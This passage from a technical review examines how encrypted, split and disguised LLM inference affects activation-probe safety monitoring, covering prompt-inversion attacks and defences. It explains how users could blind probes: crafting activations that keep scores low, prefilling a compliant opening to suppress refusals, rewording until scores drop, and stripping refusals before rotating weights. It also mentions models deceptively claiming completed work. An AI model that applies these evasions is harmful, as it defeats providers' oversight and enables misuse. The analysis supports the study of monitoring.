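pq = (p − c)(q − d) + (p − c)d + (q − d)c + cd.

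Every term on the right is either public or a public number times a shared number, so the servers can compute shares of pq without learning p or q.

*FuseFSS* uses random masks to compute comparisons and nonlinear functions. The servers reveal a number only after adding a mask to it, then use keys prepared beforehand to obtain shares of the answer. They need a new mask for every number, because two numbers hidden by the same mask would reveal their difference. Testing a probe score against a threshold is one such comparison, so the servers can reduce the score to a yes or no before anyone sees it.

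This protection fails if the two servers pool their shares. *FuseFSS* assumes that an attacker controls at most one of them. If the provider owned both, users might be protected from an intruder on one machine but not from the provider, so a separate organisation has to run the other server. *FuseFSS* also treats the model's weights as public by default, so a provider with a secret model would have to trust that organisation with the weights or secret-share them too.

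### Who can read the verdict

In the usual form of homomorphic encryption, only the user can read the score. With secret sharing, anyone who receives both shares, 43 and −41, can read it.

Sending the verdict only to the user can work when the model is deceiving that user. Suppose a hospital uses an encrypted service to summarise patient records, and the model claims to have read every record when it has read only half. The hospital is being misled, so it has good reason to decrypt the probe's score and act on it. The provider would still not know how often its model deceives people unless its customers told it.

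This arrangement does not protect against misuse. If the customer asking for a port scanner is an intruder, only the intruder receives the alert. The alert may even help the intruder, since an attacker who can read exact scores can keep rewording a request until the score drops.

Min and colleagues' encrypted switch reveals less to an attacker because it returns only the answer or a refusal. But if the switch is 0.01 instead of exactly 0, the decrypted reply still contains the blocked answer at 1% strength, and the user could recover it. To prevent this, the server adds random noise larger than that remnant to blocked replies.

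To report a user who misuses the model, the protocol has to reveal the monitor's verdict to someone other than the user. The user's machine could decrypt the verdict and send it to the provider. A dishonest user could lie, but the provider could make this difficult by having the encrypted calculation produce one of two random codes, one for "safe" and one for "harmful". The user can decrypt only the code that the monitor selected and can't guess the other. If the provider withholds the model's answer until it receives a valid code, refusing to reply doesn't help the user.

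Alternatively, several parties could each hold part of the decryption key. A provider and an outside auditor could then decrypt a verdict without the user's cooperation, but together they could also decrypt the prompt. Secret sharing depends on the same kind of trust. The organisation running the other server can release its share of the verdict, −41, while withholding its share of the activation. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme by Shamir that lets a group set how many shares are needed to recover a secret. If any two of three shares were enough, one missing party could not block a report.

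Anyone who helps reveal a verdict needs to know that it came from the agreed monitor. Otherwise, a malicious provider could label part of the prompt as a "verdict" and ask the user to decrypt it. With secret sharing, the other server takes part in the computation and can refuse to run anything except the agreed monitor. With homomorphic encryption, the user would need proof that this monitor produced the verdict.

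The provider also has nothing to check an opened verdict against. Min and colleagues point out that human review, the usual fallback in an ordinary service, is unavailable when the conversation is encrypted. In the earlier example with 930 correct alerts and 999 false ones, the provider would know which accounts had triggered alerts but not which alerts were correct. It could suspend all of those accounts or ask the customers to disclose their conversations.

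### What repeated verdicts reveal

Opening an exact score gives the provider one equation about the activation. In the example, it learns that 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2, which is true of many activations. If it then runs a probe with weights (1, 1) on the same activation and opens that score too, it learns that x₁ + x₂ = 1, and only (2, −1) satisfies both equations. In the same way, 4,096 suitably different probes would reveal an activation of 4,096 numbers, which might reveal the prompt. Whoever controls the opening therefore has to limit how many scores the provider can get from one request, including from new probes run on old ciphertexts.

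A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit. Combining the token scores before revealing anything also helps, because revealing each score for a 200-token prompt would disclose 200 numbers. But the information from verdicts adds up over time. If a company's requests set off fifty cyberattack alerts in a month, the provider can guess that the company does security work, even if every alert was false.

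The protocol could instead add up an account's verdicts while they are still hidden, and reveal only the monthly total or whether it exceeded some limit. This would restore some of the overseer's ability to link requests over time, but an investigator still could not go back and look for a pattern nobody had anticipated. Attacks spread over several messages are a particular problem. Min and colleagues tested their monitors on such attacks, and in one test the monitors let through at least 98.5% of the sessions. They leave the development of monitors that can reason over encrypted conversation histories to future work.

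With CKKS, sharing a decrypted result can also expose the user's key. In the toy cipher, the server holds the pair (871, 792), and the user decrypts it to 19. If the user sends 19 back, the server can find the key, because 792 plus 871 times the key must wrap around to 19. Only 37 fits, and the server can now read everything the user has encrypted with it. Li and Micciancio used this weakness to recover complete keys from several major encryption libraries in very little time (*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, 2021).

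Ordinary encrypted inference avoids the problem because the user keeps the results. Kanpak and Unat give this as the reason the attack does not apply to their system. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, a guide to one open-source library, explains that the danger arises when users publish results or share them with someone they don't fully trust. A user who reports scores to the provider is sharing results in this way. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues found similar weaknesses in schemes that compute exactly, and in schemes where several parties decrypt together without adding enough noise to their partial results. Adding noise should have little effect on a monitor's alerts, which depend only on which side of the threshold the score falls. But adding verdict reporting to an existing encrypted service without also adding noise could give the provider access to every prompt.

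### Speed and cost

Encrypted inference is still very slow, but it is improving fast. *EncryptedLLM* (de Castro, Escudero and colleagues, July 2025) presented a version of GPT-2 that ran one encrypted pass over 200 times faster on a graphics processor (GPU) than on an ordinary processor. By late 2025, *Cerium* could process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 295 seconds on eight H100s, according to Park and colleagues. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 25.3 seconds for the same model, prompt length and number of H100s, and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s, which are workstation GPUs. It also cites 20 seconds for a specialised system from Park and colleagues. These are the fastest results for homomorphic encryption on a model of this size, and they cover only reading the prompt.

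| System | Method | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, 128-token prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
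| Park and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-2-7B, each output token | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic encryption | GPT-2 small, each output token | One H100 | 544 s |
| *FuseFSS* | Secret sharing | GPT-2, 128 tokens | Two RTX PRO 6000s | 1.07 s |
| *FuseFSS* | Secret sharing | Llama-3.1-8B, 64 tokens | Two RTX PRO 6000s | 10.6 s |

Writing an answer takes much longer than reading a prompt, because the model has to run again for every token. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on a GPU. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports between 1.3 and 6.8 minutes per token, depending on the model and the length of the text. Even at Park and colleagues' 33 seconds per token, a 300-token port-scanning script would take two and three-quarter hours to write.

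Kanpak and Unat's figure is higher partly because their server, running on a single GPU, also chooses each token under encryption without the user's help. In many other systems, the user's machine must decrypt the model's output at each step, choose a token and send it back encrypted. For GPT-2 small, this approach would save only 2.2% of the server's time, and the user would have to stay online for 4.7 hours to produce 16 tokens.

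Park and colleagues save time by encrypting only the last 128 tokens of a prompt that can be up to 4,096 tokens long. The server processes the rest in plaintext, so an ordinary probe could monitor it, but a user who wanted to hide something would presumably put it in the encrypted tokens.

*LLM-Redactor* reports, but does not measure, a slowdown of 10,000 to 100,000 times from homomorphic encryption for models with more than 100 million parameters. The newest results may be slightly better. An RTX PRO 6000 needs about 10 milliseconds just to read the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model from memory, so an unencrypted pass over 128 tokens might take 10 to 20 milliseconds. The encrypted pass by You and colleagues took 85.3 seconds on one of these GPUs, roughly 4,000 to 9,000 times as long. For secret sharing, *LLM-Redactor* gives a slowdown of 100 to 1,000 times, and the *FuseFSS* result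 for Llama-3.1-8B is near the top of that range.

The *FuseFSS* times exclude generating the keys, which work only once. Each 64-token pass with Llama-3.1-8B uses 160 GB of keys, which take 6.6 seconds to generate. The two test GPUs also had a fast connection, whereas servers run by separate organisations might be far apart. For BERT-base, a small language model, *FuseFSS* projects that a slower long-distance connection would raise the time from 1.1 seconds to 9.9.

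At these speeds, a provider of a large commercial model is unlikely to lose much monitoring to encryption soon. The long agent sessions in which Alfano and colleagues' probe did best would be especially slow to run under encryption. Encryption is more plausible for short, sensitive requests to small models, and secret sharing is already fast enough for some of them.

*FuseFSS* warns in its impact statement that faster private inference could make abuse harder to prevent. It suggests authenticated access, rate limits and checks on outputs at the points where the system deliberately reveals them, but says these measures would only partly solve the problem. Output checks require someone other than the user to see the answer, so a service that keeps answers private would have only the access controls and rate limits. None of the three measures inspects activations, so they would offer little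 help against a model whose deceptive answer reads like an honest one.

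## Splitting a model between the user and the provider

Running a model split between two machines is far faster than running it encrypted. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) reports about 23 tokens per second from a split Llama-3-8B, whereas Park and colleagues' encrypted Llama-2-7B needed 33 seconds for each token. Under split inference, the provider and its monitors receive the activations from the user's layers unencrypted. The user's privacy depends on whether the provider can reconstruct the prompt from these activations.

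### From split learning to split inference

The method began as a way to train models. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) proposed it to let organisations in fields such as health care and finance train a model on their own data with someone else's supercomputer. The data owner runs each example through the first few layers and sends the resulting activations to the supercomputer. The supercomputer runs the remaining layers, measures the error, updates its own weights and sends back a gradient, a list of numbers that the data owner uses to update the first layers. The arithmetic is the same as on one machine, so accuracy barely changes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the split model reached 92.43% accuracy and the ordinary one 92.45%.

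In this basic version, the data owner must also send the correct answer for each example. Gupta and Raskar described a variant in which the data owner runs the last layers as well, and so can keep the answers private too. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) adapted both versions for hospitals and added a chain in which several institutions each run a few layers. Split inference uses the same layouts with a trained model, so nobody sends gradients or correct answers.

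Gupta and Raskar argued that the supercomputer's owner could not work backwards from the activations without knowing the data owner's layers. A layer's outputs can come in any order without changing what the model does, and 4,096 outputs have so many possible orders that trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. But they accepted that someone who knew the layers could build a decoder. A company that offers a split version of its own language model made all of the layers, so it already knows what it would need to build one.

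### What each party sees

| | User holds the first layers | User holds the first and last layers | Several hosts each hold a slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompt | User | User | User |
| Who sees the answer | User and provider | User | User and the last host |
| Who sees which activations | Provider: everything after the cut | Provider: the middle layers | Each host: its own slice |
| What others can record | Activations and answers | Activations | Each host: its own activations; the last host: answers too |
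| Where a probe can run | Any layer after the cut | Any middle layer | Any layer whose host agrees to run it |

**The user holds the first layers.** In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a typical version. The user's machine looks up the list of numbers for each token, runs the first five layers and sends the result to the provider, which runs the other layers and chooses each token of the answer. In the port scan example, the provider could read the script but would not receive the customer's question. A text monitor could check the script, and a probe trained on a later layer would work unchanged, because the provider's layers compute the same numbers as before. A probe that reads every layer, like the one whose cost Cunningham and colleagues estimated, would lose its first few inputs and need refitting.

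Splitting the model gives the user a new way to attack the monitor. A user who runs the first layers can send the provider any activations, including ones that no text would produce, whereas an ordinary customer can send only text. An attacker could search for activations that keep a probe's score low and still produce a harmful answer.

**The user holds the first and last layers.** In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the user's machine ran the first four and last four layers, and the provider ran the 20 or 24 in between. The last layers turn activations into words, so the provider doesn't see the answer and can't run a text monitor on it or keep a copy for an investigator. If an agent reports that all tests pass, the provider can score the activations that produced the report but can't compare the report with the test results.

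The provider also no longer chooses the tokens. The user's machine could begin the answer with "Certainly, here is the script" and have the model continue from there, which might keep it from refusing.

The provider can still do some monitoring. Each token of the answer goes back into the model as input for the next one, so the activations for every token except the last pass through the provider's layers. A probe can score the answer while the model writes it, and the provider can cut the answer short by not processing the next token.

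The provider can also guess the answer by running the activations it sends the user through its own copy of the last layers. Gu and colleagues tried this on questions about companies' financial reports. The guesses scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and gives 1 for identical texts, even though the user had trained the last layers further on private data. If the user ran those layers unchanged, the provider could compute the same probabilities for every token. It would not see which of the likely tokens the user chose, but it could probably infer that from the next token's activations.

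**Several hosts each hold a slice of the model.** Petals, built by Hugging Face and Yandex Research, lets people pool their graphics processors to run models too big for any one of them. The user runs the first slice, and each host passes its activations to the next. Every host can run a probe on its own layers, but a host that runs layers 1 to 20 cannot use a probe trained for layer 40. Nobody is clearly responsible for oversight, and volunteers who lend out their graphics processors have little reason to take it on. Gupta and Raskar suggested that a chain like this could also hide who sent a request, as the Tor network does for web traffic. The hosts would then be unable to link a question about mail servers on Tuesday to one about surviving a restart on Thursday, even if the same user sent both.

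### Recovering the prompt from activations

In 2025, several groups showed that activations reveal far more of the prompt than they appear to. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never give the same activation at the last token. A model's activations vary smoothly with its weights, so two given prompts can produce the same activation only for a vanishingly small set of weight values. Random starting weights fall outside that set with probability one, and ordinary training does not move the model into it. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with matching activations.

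Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers the prompt one token at a time. The activation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so SipIt tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed activation, then moves on to the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most a million trials, and a gradient-guided search needs far fewer. SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 small exactly, taking 28 seconds each on average. It needs the activations of every token at one layer, which is what a user sends in split inference.

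In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Dong, Meng and colleagues attacked deeper layers and longer prompts. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025), Qu, Zhou and colleagues studied a dishonest host in a chain like Petals.

| Study | Model | Activations taken after | Text | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 small | One chosen layer | 20-token prompts | 100% |
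| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Layer 5 | General questions | 99% |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Layer 2 of 32 | Prompts of up to 63 tokens | 88% |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Layer 16 of 32 | Same prompts | 69% |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Layer 32 of 32 | Same prompts | 56% |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Layer 16 of 32 | A 4,112-token medical prompt | 87% |
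| Qu and colleagues | Llama-65B | Layer 16 of 80 | Airline reviews | 93% |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-65B | Layer 64 of 80 | Airline reviews | 87% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Dong and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of the original tokens recovered with the share of recovered tokens that are correct. Qu and colleagues counted a token as recovered only if it was in the right place.

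*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier research on inverting intermediate features found recovery harder at deeper layers. Running more layers may therefore give a user some privacy, but the information does not seem to disappear. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found between the activations of two prompts was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last, so the prompts became easier to tell apart. Dong and colleagues' scores are probably lower at deeper layers because the search is difficult. Their method adjusts all the tokens together, and on deep layers it often settles on wrong ones.

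Dong and colleagues treat a safety auditor who receives activations as a possible eavesdropper. Even without the model's weights, the auditor could collect activations for its own prompts and train a second model to translate activations back into text. This approach reached an F1 score of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Giving an auditor activations instead of transcripts therefore protects users very little, and if a provider deletes prompts but stores their activations, the prompts can still be largely recovered.

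### "What Does the Server See?" and PriPert

Fan and colleagues showed that even a simple attack can recover most of a prompt from the activations the provider receives. Their attack, ActInv, starts with a list of random numbers in place of each token, runs the lists through the user's five layers and compares the result with the real activations. It adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, repeats the process 2,000 times, and then replaces each list with the nearest real token. On general questions and patients' messages to doctors, ActInv recovered at least 98% of the tokens with each of six Qwen3 models and at least 92% with each of four Falcon3 models. For Qwen3-8B, it took about seven minutes per question on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming. A provider could run it on a few suspicious requests but not on all its traffic, whereas a probe takes almost no computation.

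Larger models tended to leak more. Medical messages were harder to protect than general questions, perhaps because rare technical terms have few near neighbours to be confused with. Running more layers on the user's machine reduced the leakage when the user also set half of the numbers in each activation to zero. With this zeroing, the share of tokens recovered for Qwen3-0.6B fell from 99% with two layers to 86% with five and 70% with seven.

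Fan and colleagues also propose the perturbation amplification factor (PAF) to measure how well each component of a layer resists the attack. An attacker matches the activations only approximately, and PAF measures how much a component amplifies a small error as the attacker works back to the prompt. If a component halves every number, an error of 0.1 in its output becomes an error of 0.2 in its input, so its PAF is 2. A higher PAF should better protect the prompt. In Falcon3-1B, PAF ranged from 0.116 to 5.281. It was consistently low in all four models tested for the sigmoid, a curved function inside each layer, and Fan and colleagues conclude that such curved functions are weak points.

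That conclusion looks doubtful. For a component that multiplies a single number by j, their formula for PAF reduces to j/√(j² + 1). A component that halves its input therefore scores 0.45 and one that doubles it scores 0.89, although the halving component amplifies errors more. Their own check also gives reason for doubt. They predicted that removing a component with a high PAF would help the attacker, so PAF and the attack's success should rise together, but all four reported correlations are negative, between −0.59 and −0.81. PAF may therefore rank components in the wrong order, but the measured success of the attack and of their defence does not depend on it.

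The defence, PriPert, runs on the user's machine and sets some of the numbers in each activation to zero before sending it. It estimates how a change to each number would carry back to the prompt, then zeroes the numbers that should distort a reconstruction most. The usual method zeroes the smallest numbers. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B on general questions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 4 for accuracy and completeness.

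| Numbers set to zero | Tokens recovered, usual method | Tokens recovered, PriPert | Answer score, usual method | Answer score, PriPert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 86% | 3.51 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 96% | 41% | 1.95 | 2.73 |
| 90% | 37% | 14% | 1.47 | 2.17 |

PriPert gives more privacy and better answers than the usual method at every strength of protection, but strong protection still makes the answers much worse. It also resisted other attacks. With half the numbers set to zero, Qu and colleagues' attack recovered 46% of the tokens from Qwen3-8B, compared with 96% under the usual method. PriPert takes 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on an RTX 4090, and a phone would presumably take much longer.

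### Hiding the wording but not the subject

Plain split inference gives the user little privacy, so the provider can still monitor a great deal. A provider could promise to run probes and never reconstruct prompts, but the split would not enforce that promise. A more useful defence would hide the wording of a request but still let the provider detect, for example, that it asked for malware. This seems possible in principle, since a probe has to extract only one fact, while reconstructing a prompt requires recovering every token.

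Fan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by measuring prompt recovery and answer quality under the same defence. When PriPert set 90% of the numbers in Qwen3-0.6B's activations to zero, ActInv recovered only 2.4% of the tokens in general questions. GPT-4o still rated the answers 3.14 out of 4 for relevance, though only 1.84 for accuracy. One question asked why some people enjoy being scared by horror films or roller coasters and others don't. ActInv's reconstruction was gibberish at this strength, but the model's answer was still about people who like horror films and roller coasters. The provider's layers could hardly have written that answer unless the altered activations still carried the subject. The provider can read the answer in this layout anyway, so PriPert hides a question's wording better than its subject.

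The defence can destroy the subject along with the wording, as it did for Falcon3-1B, whose relevance score at the same strength was 0.48.

Gu and colleagues' defence, ADMI, passes the user's activations through a small network that adds noise and is trained to let through as little information about the prompt as possible. It also trains the user's last layers to differ from the provider's copy, to stop the provider from guessing the answer. On the financial questions, ADMI cut the average BLEU score of Gu and colleagues' best attack on Llama-3.2-3B from 0.87 to 0.02, while the model's task score fell only from 0.56 to 0.52. It did less well on general instructions with Qwen2.5-7B, where the attack still recovered answers with a score of 0.49. ADMI also sends an unaltered version of the early activations straight to the last layers, inside the user's machine. The good answers may therefore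 depend on information that never reaches the provider, so they are weak evidence about what a probe could read.

In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) likewise train activations to carry as little information about the prompt as possible while remaining useful for the task. They report that this reduces the attack's success by up to 35%. Whether signs of misuse would survive such training probably depends on the task. They are more likely to survive in a model that answers open-ended security questions, which has to represent what the user wants done, than in one that only sorts reviews into good and bad.

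Neither Fan and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues ran a safety probe on the protected activations. An existing probe would probably do badly at first. Its score is a sum of thousands of products, and if 90% of the activations are zero, most of those products are zero too and the old threshold no longer fits. With PriPert, the provider could fix this by applying the defence to its own labelled prompts and retraining the probe on the results. A simple experiment would settle the matter by measuring, at each strength of the defence, how many harmful requests the probe misses and how much of the text an attack recovers.

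Even a good result would hold only for users who apply the defence as intended. The defence runs on their machines and calculates which changes would most damage a reconstruction. Users could run the same calculation to find the changes that would most damage a probe. An intruder seeking a port scanner would want to hide the purpose of the request and leave the rest intact.

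## Disguising activations with noise, reordering and secret rotations

A user can avoid most of the overhead of encrypted inference by sending ordinary numbers disguised by rotation, reordering or added noise. The server can then do ordinary arithmetic on them at close to its normal speed. PriPert disguises activations by setting part of each one to zero. These disguises also interfere with the provider's probes, and several published schemes do this more reliably than they keep the prompt private.

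### Rotating activations

A rotation is a grid of numbers, Q, that turns each activation x into Qx. If the rows of Q are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), then x = (3, 1) becomes (1, 3), because 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 and 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.

The model still works if someone adjusts its weights to match. Swapping the rows and columns of Q gives Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation. If a layer normally multiplies the activations x by the weights W, the server can use WQᵀ instead, because (WQᵀ)(Qx) = Wx.

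An old probe has not been adjusted this way. With w = (1, 0), it should give x a score of 3, but on the rotated activation it computes w·Qx = 1. This equals (Qᵀw)·x, so the provider is in effect applying a different probe, Qᵀw, to x. If Q is random, the direction of Qᵀw is random too.

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves whose averages are 3 standard deviations apart, and the provider lets the probe flag 1% of harmless requests. Before the rotation, the probe catches about 75% of harmful requests. If activations vary equally in all directions, the rotation shrinks the gap to 3/64, or about 0.05 standard deviations, and the probe catches only 1.1% of harmful requests.

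Anyone who holds Q can repair the probe by giving the provider Qw. Here Qw = (0.6, 0.8), and (0.6, 0.8)·(1, 3) = 3, the original score. This always works because applying the same rotation to both lists leaves their dot product unchanged, so (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. The provider learns one score for each activation but not Q. With 4,096 independent pairs of w and Qw, however, it could solve for Q and undo the whole disguise, so the key holder has to limit the number of probes.

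If the user holds the key, an intruder could send a random list of numbers in place of Qw, and the provider could not easily tell. It would be safer for an auditor to choose the rotation and issue both the user's key and the rotated probe.

### What the server can measure without the key

Rotation preserves the length of every activation and the dot product of any two. If y = (1, 2), then Qy = (−1, 2), and both x·y and Qx·Qy equal 5. The provider can therefore tell how similar two activations are without knowing what they mean. This might let it notice the near-identical prompts of best-of-N jailbreaking, as long as the user keeps the same key.

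*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) notes that attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, also stay visible. The paper treats this as a privacy leak, but it could also help an overseer. A monitor trained on attention scores might work under any key, though the scores may carry less information about harm than activations do.

A provider could also train a new probe on the rotated activations. If Q is fixed, these separate harmful from harmless requests as well as the originals did, so training on labelled examples should produce a probe close to Qw. The examples are hard to collect without revealing Q. If the customer sends thousands of known prompts through the disguise, a provider with the original model can compute their undisguised activations and work out Q from the pairs. The customer would reveal less if its own reviewers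 labelled past requests and sent the provider only the labels.

Retraining the probe fails if each session uses a new rotation Q, because the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests changes every time. Across many sessions these directions nearly cancel out when averaged, and a probe fitted to one session is useless in the next.

### Two schemes for running transformed models

ConjFormer, the system in *Privacy from Symmetry*, applies secret rotations to open-weight models. The user fine-tunes a public model, rotates its weights and uploads them to a server. The user keeps the rotation key, along with the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers and the final step that turns the model's output back into words.

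Some parts of a standard model don't work with rotated activations. Normalisation, which rescales each activation, usually scales every coordinate by a different amount, so ConjFormer uses a single scale for all of them. The curved functions inside each layer act on each number separately, so ConjFormer uses a secret reordering there instead of a general rotation. These changes had little effect on accuracy when Yukhimchuk and colleagues fine-tuned four models on medical abstracts. ConjFormer's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was between 1.0% lower and 0.4% higher than that of the ordinary design.

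An attacker who compared an undisguised model's activations with the public token table had the right token among ten guesses more than 35% of the time. The strongest attack the researchers tried on the rotated versions succeeded at most 1.3% of the time. But they chose and designed these attacks themselves, and they warn that stronger ones may be possible if a user reuses a key or an attacker knows some of the text. If the user does not fine-tune the token table, an attacker can identify nearly every token from the length of its vector alone. Even with fine-tuning, a token in a Llama model produces the same rotated vector every time under one key, much as in a substitution cipher, so common tokens could stand out.

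Changing the key often would help, but the user would have to upload the rotated weights again each time. Even for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama 3 model, each upload would be about 2 GB at two bytes per weight. Users therefore have a reason to keep one key for a long time, which makes it easier to retrain a probe.

ConjFormer also makes oversight harder because the server runs weights that the user prepared. A user could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests before rotating its weights, and the host would have trouble detecting the change.

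*Encrypted Large Model Inference* (Buban, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Equivariant Encryption, which Nesa Research developed for networks where many untrusted machines each run part of a model. A secure server transforms the model once, before use. The machines then hold the transformed weights, and only the user or a trusted client program holds the key. Whoever transforms the model could transform a probe in the same way, so monitoring would still be possible on such a network.

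Llama-3.1-8B reportedly took 8.9% longer than usual on single requests and slightly less time than usual in batches of 256. Its confidence in the first token of an answer differed from the ordinary model's by only 0.001% on average. For a smaller model that classifies sentiment, the difference was almost 12%, which is hard to reconcile with Buban and colleagues' claim that accuracy matches that of unencrypted inference.

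The evidence for privacy is weaker. Buban and colleagues argue that a vocabulary of up to 128,000 tokens has far too many possible mappings for an attacker to try them all. They also describe cleverer attacks, such as using word frequencies or asking another language model whether a decoded exchange makes sense, but report no results for these attacks.

### Recovering text from reordered activations

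A reordering is a rotation that only moves numbers around. Shuffling the tokens of a prompt does little to a probe that scores each token separately, since the average and highest scores stay the same, but it disrupts a probe that averages neighbouring tokens, like the one Kramár and colleagues selected. Shuffling the numbers inside each activation breaks both kinds of probe, because their weights are no longer applied to the right numbers.

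An activation of 4,096 numbers can be ordered in so many ways that the total has about 13,000 digits. *PermLLM* (2024), STIP and Centaur all cited large totals like this as evidence of security. In PermLLM, the provider and the user compute on secret shares, using random values that a third party prepares in advance. To save time, they reveal reordered activations at steps that secret sharing handles slowly. In STIP, the model's developer chooses the reordering, sends the key to the user and gives the reordered weights to a separate host. Centaur adds secret sharing between developer and host but still reveals reordered activations at some steps.

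STIP has one advantage for oversight, because the developer knows the order and could give the host a correctly reordered probe without the user's cooperation.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) showed in *Hidden No More* that an attacker does not need to find the secret order. Their attack tests candidate tokens much as SipIt does, but sorts the numbers in both activations before comparing them. The lists (3, 1, −2) and (1, −2, 3) both become (−2, 1, 3), so the reordering makes no difference.

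If the tokens are shuffled too, the attacker first looks for the one activation that a one-token prompt could have produced, because the first token's activation depends on no other token. The attacker then looks for an activation that depends on that token and one more, and so on. The attacker uses a language model to predict likely tokens, so the attack needs only about 100 candidates per step and typically takes two minutes for a 50-token prompt.

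An earlier version of the paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), tested the attack on 1,000 prompts with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. When both the tokens and the numbers inside each activation were shuffled, the attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of prompts without error, depending on the model and layer.

STIP and Centaur's designers also defended the schemes' security by citing a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of data are related. They used it to argue that an attacker learns less from a reordered activation than from a random projection of the original onto one number. Thomas and colleagues reply that an attacker can learn a great deal from one number. Different activations usually have different projections, so an attacker who can test candidates may still identify the right one.

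Both schemes also withhold the token table from the host. But many models use the same table to produce their output, so the host has a reordered copy anyway. If a model doesn't reuse the table this way, the host could build its own by observing many requests.

In *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues instead propose splitting a prompt's tokens among several hosts. Each host could then run a probe only on the tokens it received.

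### Reused secrets

In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) broke KV-Cloak, a scheme that combines rotation with reordering. KV-Cloak disguises the cache, a store of intermediate results that saves a model from reprocessing earlier tokens. It shuffles each block of 16 tokens into a fresh order, one of about 21 trillion, and adds a marker to one row so that the service can undo the shuffle. But it reuses its rotation, its marker and a further mixing step across requests.

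The attacker sends a prompt that repeats a single token. All 16 rows of a block are then identical, so shuffling them changes only the position of the marker. This reduces the 21 trillion possible orderings to 16. Subtracting one version from another cancels the repeated data and exposes the marker and part of the mixing step. Because the attacker knows the repeated token, they can then work out the rotation.

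In 100 trials with different secrets, a 2,048-token calibration prompt was always long enough. The attack then recovered every token in 3,000 real users' prompts on eleven models, but not their order within each block. A language model guessed the order well enough to restore much of the meaning. When the researchers replaced the reused secrets, recovery fell to 0.4%, but it returned to 100% after the attacker sent a new calibration prompt.

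KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw, and Yi and colleagues propose protecting stored caches with real encryption. In their example, the attacker operates the storage. The service that runs the model still has the undisguised activations, so neither KV-Cloak nor encrypted storage would stop it from monitoring them.

The attack matters more for schemes that hide activations from the provider. If the disguise is fixed, anyone who can send chosen prompts through it can collect labelled examples and retrain a probe, but they may also be able to break the disguise and read everybody's text. Changing the keys frequently prevents both.

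### Adding noise

A user can hide an activation by adding random numbers, or noise, to it. In the earlier example, harmful and harmless scores were 3 standard deviations apart and the probe caught 75% of harmful requests. If the noise has twice the spread of the original scores, the total spread becomes √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 times the original, because variances add, and the gap shrinks to 3/2.24 = 1.34 standard deviations. At the same false positive rate, the probe catches only 16% of harmful requests.

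If the noise is independent for each token, averaging the scores of n tokens reduces the variance of the noise from 4 to 4/n. The table assumes that every token carries the same signal and that averaging reduces only the added noise.

| Tokens averaged | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 16 | 64% |
| 100 | 73% |
| Any number, without added noise | 75% |

Averaging does not reveal individual words, so moderate noise could in principle hide a prompt's wording but leave its subject detectable. Averaging would help less with detecting a short harmful passage in a long prompt. This calculation also simplifies real schemes, in which users often add the noise before the server's layers run, and those layers can distort the noise.

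In Split-and-Denoise, the provider runs most of the model, while the user's machine looks up the list of numbers for each token, adds noise to it and cleans up the results with a smaller model. The scheme offers a form of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system reveals. Here the limit is looser for inputs that are less alike, so the noise should hide whether a user wrote "port" or "socket" better than whether the user asked about networks or cooking. Yukhimchuk and colleagues note that the noise makes the model's answers worse and that the clean-up model has to grow with the provider's model.

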